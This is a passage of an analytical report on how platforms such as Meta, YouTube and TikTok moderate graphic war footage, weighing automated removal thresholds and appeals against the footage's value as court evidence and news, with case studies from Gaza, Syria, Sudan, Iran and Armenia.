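Meta also applied the corrected decision to identical videos by adding a copy to a matching bank that leaves them up behind a warning screen. Meta said it keeps posts that violate its rules for one year, and the Board urged it to preserve possible evidence of war crimes for longer.

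### What a lower threshold costs

The harm from a lower threshold is visible only across many posts. In a hypothetical example, users upload 100,000 videos after an attack. Of these, 2,000 are propaganda that breaks the rules and 10,000 are documentation that the rules allow. The example assumes the filter makes no errors on the other 88,000.

| | High threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Propaganda removed, of 2,000 | 1,600 (80%) | 1,900 (95%) |
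| Documentation removed, of 10,000 | 1,000 (10%) | 4,000 (40%) |
| Share of removals that are correct | 62% | 32% |

Lowering the threshold removes 300 more pieces of propaganda and 3,000 more pieces of documentation, or ten pieces of documentation for every piece of propaganda. The classifier is only partly responsible for this ratio. The removal rate rises by 30 percentage points for documentation and 15 for propaganda, so the ratio would be two to one if there were equal numbers of each. It is ten to one because there is five times as much documentation. Documentation is likely to outnumber propaganda by a wide margin when civilians are under attack and filming it, which is also when a company is most tempted to lower its thresholds.

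An overall accuracy figure would hide this damage. At the lower threshold the filter removes 40% of the documentation but still leaves up 94,000 of the 98,000 permitted videos, and a company could truthfully publish that 96% figure.

Before its Al-Shifa decision, the Oversight Board had recommended that Meta publish the number of automated removals under each rule and the share it reversed after human review. In that decision, the Board still urged Meta to make progress on this.

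### Appeals to the same classifier

A second check is useful only if it can catch errors that the first one missed. Suppose the owners of all 4,000 wrongly removed videos in the example appealed. A human reviewer who judged nine in ten correctly would restore 3,600. Rerunning the same classifier on the same files with the same threshold would restore none, because it would compute the same scores.

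A platform could automatically reject appeals only when the filter gave the removed post a very high score, and send the rest to human reviewers. That would save a lot of work, and most posts with very high scores may well be violations. But the documentation with the highest scores is likely to be the most graphic, such as footage of dead children after a strike, so the people who posted it would be the least likely to have a person review their appeal.

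Automatically rejecting appeals can also distort the figures that companies publish. If a platform measures accuracy by the share of appealed removals it reverses, every automatic rejection makes a removal count as correct. A low reversal rate might then mean either that the filter was accurate or that nobody had reviewed the appeals.

The practice also affects people who want a post taken down. In a 2024 decision on three posts about the war in Gaza, the Oversight Board found that Meta had closed the complainants' appeals without human review after an automated tool assessed them.

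The obvious reason to automate appeals is their volume. According to the Associated Press's *Meta’s Oversight Board reversed initial decisions to remove 2 videos* (2023), the Oversight Board's daily average of appeals that users marked as related to the Middle East and North Africa almost tripled in the weeks after 7 October. People were also posting more about the region, so the increase does not measure errors.

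### Uneven coverage of languages

A classifier trained on few labelled examples in a language, or on examples labelled by reviewers who do not know the dialect, is more likely to react to single words and miss how they are used in a sentence. Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen (2025) mention in *Who Should Set the Standards?* that Facebook used to remove posts for the Arabic word *shahid* ("martyr") and in 2024 lifted this ban for posts that break no other rule. Many Arabic speakers use the word for civilians killed in war, so it often appears in captions that name the dead.

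Researchers asked Arab users for posts that Facebook had deleted and collected 448, most about the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Ten Arabic-speaking annotators judged each post against Facebook's published standards. They found no violation in about 60% of their judgements, and in 71% they personally thought the post needed no moderation.

Facebook's error rate in Arabic may be lower than 60%. People were probably more likely to submit deletions they considered unfair, and the annotators may have shared the submitters' view of the conflict. Magdy and colleagues did not collect deleted posts in Hebrew or English for comparison, so the study cannot show that Arabic fared worse. It also does not establish whether software or a person deleted each post. Some users evidently suspected software, because they began to write in an old, dotless form of Arabic script that the filters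 could not read.

A human rights assessment that Meta commissioned from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility provides better evidence of a difference between languages. According to the Oversight Board, the assessment found unintentional bias in Meta's policies and practice that affected Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users differently. Language cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the Al-Shifa video was removed even though its caption was in English as well as Arabic.

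Filters also target some groups more than others. GIFCT's database at first accepted only images and videos from groups on the United Nations sanctions list for al-Qaeda and ISIS. GIFCT has since added other categories, partly to address what it calls a bias towards Islamist extremism in the wider field of counterterrorism. An article on the law and policy site Just Security argues that over-removal will affect Muslim and Middle Eastern communities most. It quotes a Twitter employee who said that aggressive enforcement against ISIS could also flag Arabic-language broadcasters, and that society generally accepted "inconveniencing some others" to ban ISIS.

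Even a filter that was equally accurate in every language would remove more from people living through a war, because they post more documentation. Instructions to moderators offer limited protection, because a filter can remove a post before a moderator sees it. The Intercept reports that Meta once told its moderators not to remove gruesome documentation of Russian air strikes on Ukrainian civilians, and that no such instruction is known for Palestinians. Yet in the BBC's 2023 test, Instagram removed three of Ihor Zakharenko's films of dead Ukrainian civilians within a minute.

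### Over-removal in an emergency

The case for lowering thresholds in a crisis is that nobody can undo a killing incited by a post the filter missed, whereas a platform can restore a wrongly removed video once the danger has passed. Attackers broadcast their violence on 7 October. The Oversight Board accepts that a crisis can justify exceptional temporary measures, including tighter limits on expression.

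The argument fits some of Meta's changes better than others. According to the Oversight Board, the company lowered its thresholds for graphic violence as well as for incitement, hate speech and bullying. A graphic violence classifier detects injuries and blood, and footage of wounded children is not a call to kill. Such footage can provoke revenge whatever the poster intended, but so can television news, and a platform that acted on this risk alone would have to hide footage of the worst crimes most thoroughly.

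Lower thresholds also do little against copies of a known attack video, since database matching already finds those. They help most in the first minutes or hours, before anyone has added the video to a database, so a livestreamed massacre is a good reason to lower thresholds briefly but not to keep them low.

Wrongful removal can also do irreversible harm, since most users never appeal and news becomes outdated. The Board added that removing footage of attacks can endanger lives too, by withholding information that people nearby need for their safety. It considered a warning screen enough to protect viewers from seeing distressing footage unwillingly.

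On 11 December 2023, 65 days after the attack, Meta still had not returned its thresholds to their earlier level. The Board pointed out that by the time of the Al-Shifa post, the problem was no longer attackers broadcasting their own atrocities. Few journalists could enter Gaza, so ordinary people's footage mattered more.

The Board concluded that safety concerns do not justify erring towards removing graphic material that raises awareness of possible war crimes. This principle is easier to apply to one video than to a filter, because a filter that cannot recognise purpose must leave up some propaganda to spare documentation. Whether it is right to leave up the 300 extra pieces of propaganda in the example to keep 3,000 pieces of documentation depends on how many of the 300 would lead someone to kill, which nobody has measured. The safety argument for removal is convincing for the first hours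 of an attack and for posts that call for violence, but not for keeping a graphic-violence threshold low for two months.

In June 2026 Ofcom recommended that platforms prepare crisis protocols. Digital Watch's *Ofcom confirms platform crisis protocols under UK Online Safety Act* reports that the regulator expects companies to record key decisions and later review whether their response worked. If those reviews counted wrongful removals as well as missed violations, they could supply the figures missing for Gaza.

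## Evidentiary value

The evidentiary value of a video is its usefulness for establishing facts in a court or an official investigation, whatever the motive of the person who posted it. A killer's film of a murder, posted to terrify the victim's relatives, may help a prosecutor more than anything the relatives filmed. Because platforms rightly forbid some videos that prosecutors need, even a complete count of wrongful removals would leave out some of the evidence that platforms remove.

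### What an investigator needs

A video is relevant if it bears on a fact that someone has to prove. Some of those facts concern the crime, such as who died, how, and whether the dead were civilians or prisoners. Others concern responsibility, such as who fired, who gave the order and who commanded the unit. Lawyers call proof of responsibility "linkage evidence". It is often harder to find than proof of the crime, because witnesses can film a ruined street, but commanders have good reason to keep their orders secret.

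The investigator must show that the video is authentic, meaning that it is what the prosecution claims it is, and establish when and where it was filmed. The chain of custody, a record of everyone who held the file and what they did to it, must also be intact.

The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), written by the UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, gives guidance on using online material as evidence. It is not binding on courts. It tells investigators to judge first whether an item looks relevant and reliable, and whether it is likely to disappear. If it is likely to disappear, they should save the best version they can find at once and verify it later. The Protocol warns that graphic material, which can be especially useful as proof, is among the most likely to disappear.

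For court, investigators should at minimum save the web address, the page's source code and a dated capture of the whole page. Ideally they also save the video file, its metadata, the accompanying comments and account details, and a note of who collected it and on which machine. They then compute a hash of the file. Platforms' filters use hashes to find other copies of a file, while investigators use them to show that nobody has altered it, by checking that the hash at trial matches the hash at collection. Investigators store one untouched copy and analyse duplicates.

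The International Criminal Court (ICC) has its own technical rules for digital evidence. According to The Engine Room's *Resources for Human Rights Documenters*, the rules require metadata that includes the source, the original author and the chain of custody in chronological order.

Investigators cannot use a hash to determine what happened to a video before they saved it. For that period, OHCHR recommends examining the source, the file and the content. Analysts can check whether the account's posting history suggests its owner was in the country and whether the file shows signs of editing. They can often find where the video was filmed by matching buildings or hills to satellite images (geolocation) and estimate the time of day from the length of shadows (chronolocation).

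A re-uploaded copy is harder to verify than the original file. The original on a phone usually contains the time of recording and the type of device, and sometimes the coordinates. Platforms often convert uploads into files that play more smoothly, which removes the original metadata or replaces it with data about the new file. If a stranger downloads the converted video and posts it again, the new post shows the stranger's account and upload time. The picture may be blurrier, and the stranger may have cut the first ten seconds, in which someone gives an order. Investigators can seldom be sure they have found the earliest version, since people may have shared the video in private messages first.

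A copy without its original metadata is still usable. OHCHR does not consider an unknown author disqualifying, because the buildings and shadows in the picture remain. But analysts may have to work out from those shadows what they could have read directly in the original's metadata.

### Posted videos in court

On 15 August 2017 the International Criminal Court issued a warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a commander in the Al-Saiqa Brigade, which was fighting around Benghazi, Libya. The court's *Warrant of Arrest* (2017) describes seven filmed incidents in which 33 people died. In three of them al-Werfalli shoots captives himself. In three more he raises his left hand and sweeps it down, and the men beside him fire. In the last he reads from a document that he calls a decision, to be carried out "today 17/07/2017", and directs the killing of 20 people, one of whom he shoots. The video of this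 incident appeared on social media six days later, and data suggested that it had been uploaded in the Benghazi area.

The videos therefore provided evidence of the killings, the orders, a date and a rough location. The judges also relied on witness interviews, internal orders and reports by international organisations, which helped to establish al-Werfalli's rank and the existence of an armed conflict. The posting of the videos, together with the frequency and cruelty of the killings, persuaded the judges that he would not obey a summons and that they should order his arrest.

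The judges needed only "reasonable grounds to believe" that al-Werfalli had committed the crimes, a far lower standard than a conviction requires. Gunmen killed him in Benghazi in 2021, so the videos were never tested at trial. Human Rights Watch notes that ICC investigators were following these crimes as they happened and could save the videos, whereas they usually begin work long afterwards.

Posted material met the higher standard in Stockholm in February 2017, when Haisam Omar Sakhanh stood trial for his part in executing seven captured government soldiers in Idlib province in May 2012. Sakhanh, a Syrian, had joined a rebel group called the Suleiman combat group, which filmed the killings. According to English versions of the judgments from Eurojust (2017), the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, forensic experts found very strong indications that the main film had not been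 manipulated. They counted at least six shots by Sakhanh, who admitted taking part.

Sakhanh argued in his defence that a lawful court had sentenced the soldiers to death after a fair trial. The Stockholm judges accepted that a rebel group can set up courts under certain conditions, so it mattered how long the soldiers had been prisoners before they died.

The group's own posts established the capture and its timing. Late on 4 May, it announced on Facebook that its fighters were carrying out an operation. The next morning, it reported that the attack had lasted from midnight to 3 a.m. on 5 May and that its fighters had captured nine men alive.

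The end of the interval took more reasoning. A film of the prisoners lined up before the execution was on YouTube by 11:04 on 7 May. The shadows in that film and in the execution film were those of sundown, and Sakhanh had said that the killing followed soon after the line-up. The last sundown before the upload was at 19:23 on 6 May, a little over 40 hours after the attack ended. The court put the maximum interval at 41 hours.

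Sakhanh objected that the group's posts ran late, because fighters sent their news to administrators abroad who then published it. Late news of the attack would have helped him, because an earlier capture would have left more time before the soldiers were killed. But the Facebook post stated the hours of the attack, and the appeal judges saw no reason to doubt them. A late upload of the film could only mean that the soldiers had died even sooner after their capture.

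The posts were only part of the evidence. A Syrian judge who had defected testified that no courts existed in that countryside at the time, and Sakhanh had told the police that the prisoners "slept one night there". The films include a speech about revenge before the shooting. The appeal judges wrote that they would have reached the same conclusion even if the gap between capture and shooting had been a few days longer. Sakhanh received a life sentence.

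The Swedish prosecutors had information from Google on when the films went online and data from the US authorities on the Facebook accounts. An outside archive can save a film and the page around it, but only the company holds the internal records, and a copy of the film does not fully replace them if the company erases them.

In July 2025 the Stockholm District Court (2025) convicted Osama Krayem over the murder of a Jordanian pilot, whom the Islamic State burned alive in a cage. The group had released a film of the killing in February 2015. The presiding judge said Krayem was at the scene in uniform, armed, and "allowed himself to be filmed" (*Sweden jihadist jailed for life over Jordan pilot burned alive*). The film showed another man lighting the fire, and Krayem denied intent. On that question, the court weighed the film's significance together with his Facebook activity and what people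 knew about the Islamic State when he joined. The Svea Court of Appeal upheld his life sentence (*Conviction also in the Court of Appeal*, 2025).

Few films fit a ban on terrorist propaganda as clearly as this one, so any platform that blocked it applied its rules correctly. But more than ten years after its release, the film was evidence in a murder trial.

### Films made to boast

On 26 October 2025 the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group at war with Sudan's army, captured the city of El Fasher in Darfur after 18 months of fighting. Its fighters posted videos of themselves detaining, beating and killing people. For Lighthouse Reports' *The Killing Fields of El Fasher*, journalists working with Sky News and Sudan War Monitor archived dozens of videos filmed by RSF soldiers and shared on TikTok, Facebook and other platforms between 25 and 31 October.

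*El Fasher* (2026), by the Centre for Information Resilience, a non-profit that verifies footage of conflicts, identifies ten videos in which armed fighters shoot unarmed men in civilian clothes. The Centre's analysts verified six of them. In four videos, an RSF commander known as Abu Lulu fires at unarmed men.

RSF supporters celebrated Abu Lulu online, and one account posted an AI-generated picture of him as a copper statue. A rule against glorifying violence covers both that picture and an execution film that a fighter posts to boast. A filter that removed both would be applying the rule correctly, even though only the film records a crime. Better recognition of the poster's intent would have prevented the removal of the Al-Shifa video, whose owner wanted to raise awareness, but it would make a filter more likely to remove the films from El Fasher.

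Less dramatic clips, recorded by the suspects themselves, also provided linkage evidence. In one video, from an army base that the RSF had just captured, the analysts recognised the group's deputy commander, Abdulrahim Dagalo. Another video placed him at the city's Saudi Hospital on 4 November. The analysts matched clothes and belongings across 15 videos from three places to follow a column of detainees, probably more than 700 people, out of the city. In some of these clips, fighters take selfies with the prisoners. Some men seen celebrating inside the base reappear in other footage beside bodies or detainees.

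One commander, Edres Kafuti, posted a video of himself and other fighters mocking two detained men, one of them blindfolded. The account later disappeared from TikTok for unclear reasons, but the analysts had saved the video.

Several accounts also wrongly claimed that a video of an execution showed the Saudi Hospital, but analysts traced it to a university building. The World Health Organization reported 460 deaths at the hospital, yet the Centre for Information Resilience verified no film of killings there. RSF sources told Lighthouse Reports that at least 7,000 people had died in and around the city. Compared with that number, ten execution videos are a small and uneven sample.

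Analysts' identifications are also not sufficient proof in court. OHCHR warns that identifying a person from bodily features usually requires a trained forensic expert, like those who compared images of Sakhanh.

### The argument against destroying it

Atrocity footage can be decisive in a case, and often nobody can tell how valuable it is when it goes online. This seems to imply that a platform should not destroy it on a quick judgement, but each step of that argument needs testing.

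The trials support the claim that such footage can be decisive alongside other evidence. By 2020 Human Rights Watch knew of at least ten convictions in Germany, Finland, the Netherlands and Sweden in cases that were linked to war crimes in Iraq and Syria and involved images shared on social media. The images may have played a minor part in some of these cases, but they were central in others. In 2019, for example, a Dutch court convicted a man of a war crime for posing beside a corpse on a crucifix and posting the photograph on Facebook.

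Sceptics reply that little online footage meets court standards and that most cases rely on other evidence, such as witnesses and documents. Nobody seems to have measured the share of footage that meets those standards, but it is probably small. Syrian Archive's database of 212 suspected chemical attacks contains 861 videos, most of them from YouTube, while the group's collection has about 1.75 million YouTube videos. The ratio is about one in 2,000, though chemical attacks are only one type of crime.

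Online footage also covers some crimes better than others. A prosecutor who relied on social media would see public shootings but miss many rapes. OHCHR points out that women who share a phone with male relatives may not post about sexual violence, and that such violence often happens in private, where it is less likely to be recorded.

The reply shows that decisive footage is rare, so a platform cannot be expected to treat every violent clip as a court exhibit. It does not refute the first premise, which requires only that some footage is decisive. It also leaves out the use of footage as a lead, since a video with no metadata and an unknown author may be weak evidence in court but still direct the police to a suspect. Before the forensic tests were done, Italian police recognised Sakhanh in footage of the execution, and Swedish police opened their investigation after learning that he was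 living in Sweden.

His case also supports the second premise, that footage can have value nobody can see at upload. The films went online in May 2012, Sakhanh arrived in Sweden in June 2013, and the police arrested him in March 2016. In 2012 no reviewer could have known that the shadows in the film would help answer his defence about a rebel court.

Footage can also be valuable evidence when it doesn't appear to show a crime. In September 2015 the US-led coalition fighting the Islamic State posted a video of an air strike near Mosul, Iraq, and described the target as a car-bomb factory. Bassim Razzo, an Iraqi, recognised his own home and his brother's in the video. The strike had killed four members of his family. According to Human Rights Watch, the coalition took the video down in November 2016, after a journalist asked about the strike, but journalists had kept a copy. The coalition later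 offered Razzo compensation, which he refused as far too small.

The value of some footage is obvious. Anyone who watches al-Werfalli shoot a kneeling man can see that a prosecutor would want the film, so there is no excuse for destroying it. Spam and pornographic advertisements will almost never help a war crimes court, so uncertainty about evidentiary value cannot justify keeping everything. The hard cases are clips like the celebrations in the El Fasher base, which became useful only when analysts compared them with other clips. A reviewer or a model that judges one post at a time cannot make that comparison.

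Even if both premises hold, the conclusion depends on the drawbacks of keeping the material. Keeping a worthless video wastes some storage, whereas erasing the only copy of a decisive one cannot be undone. But these files show people being humiliated and killed, and a leak could expose witnesses to reprisals. OHCHR itself tells investigators to avoid collecting more than they need and to set rules for deletion. The argument therefore supports delaying deletion long enough for investigators to learn what they need, with strict control over who can see the files, but not unlimited storage.

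Copies held elsewhere can reduce the damage when a platform removes footage, if the footage was public long enough for people to copy it. Bellingcat found that many of the posts behind its work on Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17, which a missile shot down over Ukraine in 2014, had gone offline by the time lawyers asked for its results. It spent significant time looking for other copies and archived pages, which did reduce the loss, and the Dutch-led investigation eventually issued four arrest warrants. When a filter blocks a video during upload, other people never get the chance to copy it from the platform.

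### Keeping a copy without keeping it public

A platform can remove an execution film from public view and still preserve it as evidence, because a court needs only the file. In one video from El Fasher, fighters make three detained men say "Abu Lulu is my master" before shooting them. Keeping the video public repeats their humiliation and gives the killers the audience they wanted.

Courts and researchers already use sensitive material without making it public. In Sakhanh's trial, the Stockholm judges watched some of the films behind closed doors and kept them confidential. The Centre for Information Resilience removed links to graphic footage from its public report and shares them on request. In 2018 Facebook removed pages and accounts tied to Myanmar's military, after they had helped spread hatred of the Rohingya, but it preserved the data and gave some of it to UN investigators in 2020.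 An evidence archive, a secure store that investigators can apply to use, would make such arrangements routine.

Removal hinders investigators even when a copy survives. Razzo could identify the houses near Mosul because the video was public. If a filter blocks a video within seconds, a prosecutor may never learn that it exists, and ICC investigators have no search warrants or subpoenas of their own to look for it.

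On 30 October 2025, after the videos of Abu Lulu had spread widely, the RSF announced his arrest and published a picture of him in handcuffs. The Centre for Information Resilience could not confirm the arrest or whether he was still in detention. The timing suggests that the announcement was a response to public anger. If so, it depended on people seeing the videos, and a copy in a secure archive could not have had the same effect.

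## Journalistic value and raising awareness

In early April 2022, as news spread of the killing of civilians in Bucha, a town near Kyiv, Facebook temporarily blocked hashtags that people were using to document the deaths. According to EFF, Meta explained that it automatically scans for violent content and takes it down. Blocking the hashtags made the posts harder to find while the killings were news, though it deleted no files that a prosecutor might have needed.

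Journalistic value is the public's interest in seeing documentation now. A sealed copy cannot inform the public, even if it satisfies a court. Journalistic value also tends to fall within days, while evidentiary value can grow for years, as it did for the execution films from Idlib before the Stockholm trial.

Unlike evidentiary value, the journalistic value of execution footage depends partly on who posts it and how. A post that gives the place and date and condemns the killing is a report, but the same footage on the killer's page may be a threat. Platforms' exceptions for news and awareness-raising therefore depend on context.

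Footage can have journalistic value even if the person who recorded it is not an accredited journalist. Most war footage comes from residents, rescue workers, activists and fighters, few of whom have accreditation. Professional status does not reliably protect a post either. Meta took down a documentary by the Urdu service of Voice of America, the US government's international broadcaster, because it revealed the identities of children whom a killer had abused and murdered in Pakistan in the 1990s. In the Oversight Board's *News Documentary on Child Abuse in Pakistan* (2024), a majority of members held that Meta should have left it up because of its news value.

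### The exceptions and who may apply them

The Al-Shifa case exposed a gap that remains in Meta's *Violent and Graphic Content* policy. The introduction allows for content that raises awareness, but the clause on the worst injuries has no such exception. Many war images don't need one, because Meta allows adults to see most videos of violent death behind a warning screen, and still pictures of even the worst injuries. The gap affects videos that show dismemberment, exposed organs, charred bodies or throat-slitting outside a medical setting.

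The Board asked Meta to write an exception into the clause. Meta consulted on the proposal and kept its existing practice of removing such videos by default and allowing them with a warning label when there is additional context. Only specialists can make that judgement, after someone escalates the post from ordinary review to a more senior team. A witness with no contacts at Meta or in the press has little chance of getting a post escalated.

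Meta often corrects wrongful removals without considering why the content was posted. The Oversight Board's *Graphic Content in Awareness-Raising Context* (2026) covers four posts that Meta removed in error and later restored. One, from a Ukrainian news organisation, was about a soldier who had crawled for five days from Russian captivity with his throat cut, which the organisation called evidence of torture. Meta restored this post because the wound appeared in still images, which the rule allows behind a warning screen. It restored the other three because the injuries were too mild or too hard to see to break the rule. A reviewer could therefore have corrected all four errors without considering the purpose of the posts.

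Meta also has a newsworthiness allowance, which lets it leave up a post that breaks almost any of its rules if the public interest outweighs the risk of harm. It introduced the allowance in 2016 after criticism for removing the Vietnam War photograph "Napalm Girl". According to Meta's *Our approach to newsworthy content*, posts from any source are eligible, and the company considers whether a country is at war, whether it has a free press and whether the post concerns politics. Only specialist teams can grant the allowance, and they rarely do.

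| Year to 1 June | Newsworthiness decisions | For politicians | For everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 68 | 13 | 55 |
| 2023 | 69 | 9 | 60 |
| 2024 | 32 | 14 | 18 |
| 2025 | 44 | 20 | 24 |

These figures are worldwide and cover every rule, not only graphic violence. Some decisions apply to more than one post, including six of the 44 in the last row, so the number of posts is higher. But Facebook alone acted on 25.5 million pieces of graphic violence in the first quarter of 2020, and an allowance that Meta grants a few dozen times a year cannot correct errors on that scale. In a 2026 case about a passport, the Oversight Board asked Meta to explain how it weighs the factors against each other. Meta declined in August, according to its *Oversight Board recommendations*.

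In a more promising change on the same list, Meta partly agreed in January 2026 to the Board's request to enrol people who do journalism in countries with little media freedom in a programme that gives selected accounts an extra review. The request included people who do not meet Meta's criteria for a news organisation.

YouTube makes exceptions for videos with educational, documentary, scientific or artistic context, and for some others in the public interest. It first checks whether a video breaks a rule, then looks for information such as who appears in it, where and when the events took place, and why someone posted it. In *A look at how we treat educational, documentary, scientific, and artistic content*, YouTube says it applies its policies consistently regardless of the speaker.

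YouTube's *Violent or graphic content policies* require uploaders who rely on educational context to include it in a graphic video's images or sound, not just in its title or description. But the same policies allow context in the title or description for footage of war zones, civil unrest and humanitarian crises. Someone who uploads a raw clip from a bombed street with a careful caption cannot be sure which rule a reviewer will apply.

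YouTube may refuse any exception for footage that a perpetrator filmed during a deadly attack, and for unedited copies of films by violent terrorist or criminal groups. These categories include much of the material with the highest value as evidence. In an older version of its guidance, YouTube wrote that "our content reviewers" decide on exceptions, but the newer version uses only "we". The new wording leaves room for automated decisions but does not show that YouTube makes them.

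In December 2025, YouTube extended its public interest wording to several more policies, according to Naidu's (2025) *YouTube details out criteria for educational, artistic, and public interest exceptions*, written for Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes to platforms' rules. The new examples were parliamentary proceedings, campaign speeches and debates over government actions. These help politicians more than people who film wars, though YouTube already listed war-zone footage as a possible exception.

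In a 2025 submission to Jersey's parliament, TikTok listed its public interest exceptions as documentary, educational, medical and scientific, counterspeech, satirical and artistic. The list has no category for news, so a witness's clip would presumably have to count as documentary. TikTok may put an opt-in screen over such a clip or keep it out of the For You feed of recommended videos. ConductAtlas, which monitors companies' terms, found three substantive changes in the TikTok rules that took effect in September 2026. All three concern regulated goods, so the exceptions probably still stand.

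Under Article 1(3) of the EU regulation on terrorist content, material does not count as terrorist content if it is shared for educational, journalistic, artistic or research purposes, or to prevent or counter terrorism. An assessment must determine the "true purpose" of sharing it, which guards against armed groups posing as news outlets. The exemption applies both to removal orders from authorities and to platforms' own measures under the regulation. When platforms use technical measures, Article 5 requires safeguards, in particular human oversight and verification.

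A classifier score cannot establish a video's true purpose, which depends on who posted it, for whom and with what history. Under the regulation's preamble, authorities and platforms should also take journalistic standards into account when the poster has editorial responsibility. The exemption covers both a newspaper and a resident with a phone, but the newspaper can point to such standards more easily.

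### Two videos from Iran

In January 2026 Iranian security forces cracked down on nationwide protests against the government, and on 8 January the authorities cut off internet access. Amnesty International reported that the forces had used firearms and prohibited weapons against protesters, killing many people.

The Oversight Board's *Graphic Videos From Iran* (2026), published on 1 September, concerns two videos that different users posted on Instagram in February. One shows severely injured and apparently dead people in what its caption says is a Tehran hospital on 8 January. The Farsi caption opens with a warning about distressing scenes and argues that nobody can dismiss what happened as "accidents". The other video shows bodies in morgues in the northeastern city of Mashhad after the killings of 9 January. Its caption also warns viewers and says the footage reveals the true scale of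 the tragedy.

Meta removed both the Tehran and Mashhad videos. The user who posted the Tehran video told the Board that they were a professional journalist and accused Meta of "aiding in the erasure of history". The user who posted the Mashhad video wanted to help people find the bodies of their relatives. After the Board raised the appeals, Meta admitted that both removals were wrong and restored the videos for adults behind warning screens.

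Meta said it restored them because both captions contained awareness-raising language and both videos showed bodies wrapped in bags in a medical setting. The medical setting alone would probably have been enough, because Meta's published rule allows videos of exposed organs in a medical context behind a warning screen. If the users had filmed the same injuries on the street, Meta would have removed the videos by default, and the users would have depended on a specialist to notice their captions.

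The Board did not establish whether a filter or a person had removed the videos. Either way, the users had warned viewers and explained the footage, as the exceptions seem to require. Meta corrected the mistake only when the Board, an outside body with a small caseload, selected the case.

The Board argued that such posts matter most soon after the events they show, so restoring them later cannot undo the harm. This argument applies less well here, because the users posted three to seven weeks after the killings. Some of the news value had already gone before Meta acted, perhaps because of the shutdown. But a shutdown also makes late footage more valuable, since people outside the country have seen so little, and a family still looking for a body needs the video however old it is.

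### Two videos of prisoners

Under the Third Geneva Convention, a state that holds prisoners of war must protect them from insults and "public curiosity". In May 2022 Meta added a rule against posts that reveal a prisoner of war's identity by name, identification number or face. Its internal guidance requires staff to remove such a post even if the user condemns the prisoner's treatment. A post meant to raise awareness is therefore not exempt, and can stay up only under the newsworthiness allowance.

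In October 2022, a Facebook page that documents alleged Azerbaijani war crimes posted a video of soldiers who appear to be Azerbaijani pulling Armenian soldiers out of rubble. Black squares hide the captors' faces but not the captives'. Some captives appear to be injured and others dead. At the end, an unseen man shouts abuse at an injured soldier and orders him to stand. The user added an age warning and an appeal to the world to stop the aggressors.

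According to the Oversight Board's *Armenian prisoners of war video* (2023), fewer than 100 people had viewed the post and nobody had reported it. Meta's security staff found it after seeing the video on Twitter. Specialists granted a newsworthiness allowance within two days and decided on a warning screen, but technical and human errors delayed the screen by about a month. Meta then referred its decision to the Board. The Board upheld it and asked for a protocol to preserve evidence of atrocities.

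Meta had no evidence that videos like this were causing further harm to prisoners in that conflict, and it saw international organisations using them to press Azerbaijan to end the mistreatment. The Board added that the public had a right to know about the captures and the conditions of detention, and that the video showed some of the men alive. It also said the post had added to the pressure on Azerbaijan in real time. That is implausible for a post with fewer than 100 views, although copies elsewhere may well have had that effect.

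On 27 August 2023 a Facebook user with about 32,000 followers posted a video from Sudan in which a member of the Rapid Support Forces shows a captive in the back of a military vehicle, describes him as a foreigner and threatens to capture the leaders of Sudan's army. The caption refers to "devilish Brotherhood brigades". Three users reported the post, but Meta's systems gave it low scores for severity and likely reach and closed the reports without human review. Meta removed the video in October, after one of those users appealed to the Oversight Board. In *Sudan’s Rapid Support Forces Video Captive*, Board members agreed that it had to come down.

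The two cases are hard to compare directly because Meta removed the Sudanese video mainly for spreading the words of a group it classes as terrorist, a rule that played no part in the Armenian case. Comparing each video with the same footage under a different caption is a clearer test. If a human rights group had posted the Sudanese video to condemn the capture, that rule would not have applied, because it exempts captions that condemn or report. The ban on identifying prisoners would still have applied, so the post would have needed a newsworthiness allowance. If an Azerbaijani soldier had posted the Armenian video to gloat, most of the Board's reasons for keeping it up would no longer have applied.

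Viewers see the same man's face in each of these versions. The poster's purpose affects how much the public gains from the video much more than it affects the harm to the prisoner. Knowing the purpose is therefore not enough to decide whether such a video should stay up.

The Sudanese case also exposed a weakness in leaving these judgements to specialists. In the Armenian decision, the Board had approved of Meta's requirement that only specialists enforce the ban on identifying prisoners. It later learned that Meta does not instruct ordinary moderators to look for such posts or pass them on, so many of these posts probably stay online. Specialists also make too few decisions to train a classifier. The Board asked for a dedicated team to look for this material during conflicts.

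### Dignity, families and viewers

People in captivity cannot refuse to be filmed or ask a platform to take the video down. In its submission on the Armenian case, IFHV, an institute for the law of armed conflict at Ruhr University Bochum, argued that Meta had failed in its legal duty because the video made at least one prisoner identifiable and no compelling public interest justified that.

Whether the Geneva Conventions bind a social media company is disputed. IFHV argued that they apply because Meta's activities in this case were closely linked to the conflict. ARTICLE 19, a free expression group, also argued in *Submission Case 2023-004-FB-MR (Armenian prisoner of war video)* (2023) that Meta must respect the law of war, but it asked for case-by-case assessment that considers both the public interest and the prisoner's protection. The Board relied on the UN's voluntary principles for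 business and interpreted them in light of the Conventions.

A senior legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which monitors compliance with the Conventions, has gone further and called for platforms to systematically remove images of prisoners of war and fallen fighters, as far as feasible. The case for this is strong, since captors can use such images as propaganda, prisoners may face suspicion or violence when they return home, and their relatives can face ostracism. The Board itself acknowledged that severe harm can follow even when the person who posts means well.

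The Board argued against systematic removal by citing the pictures from Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, which led to public condemnation and several prosecutions in 2004. Removal can also harm families. The Conventions entitle prisoners to tell their relatives where they are, but captors do not always allow it. The Syria Justice and Accountability Centre's *A Response to Meta's Request for Comment on Armenian Prisoner of War* points out that a video on Facebook may then be a family's only way to learn what happened. The Centre, which has collected more than two million videos from the Syrian war, describes how relatives searched newly published footage of a massacre in Tadamon, a district of Damascus, for missing family members. Some then came forward with information.

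Blurring the prisoners' faces would remove much of this conflict while still showing the public how the captors treated them. The Centre proposed that Meta leave the Armenian video up but hide the prisoners' faces and show the perpetrators', the reverse of the uploaded version. Families could ask the ICRC about the original, if the ICRC agreed to hold it.

The Board's two decisions are hard to reconcile on this point. In the Sudanese case, it cited ICRC guidance that publishers must obscure a prisoner's identity in any degrading scene, even when there is a reason to publish. Yet it had earlier approved a video that shows injured Armenians being abused with their faces visible. The Board noted that Meta offered users no tool for blurring faces in videos, though such tools exist elsewhere online. Blurring can also remove proof that a missing prisoner is alive, so Meta has sometimes left faces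 visible when that was potentially in the prisoner's interest.

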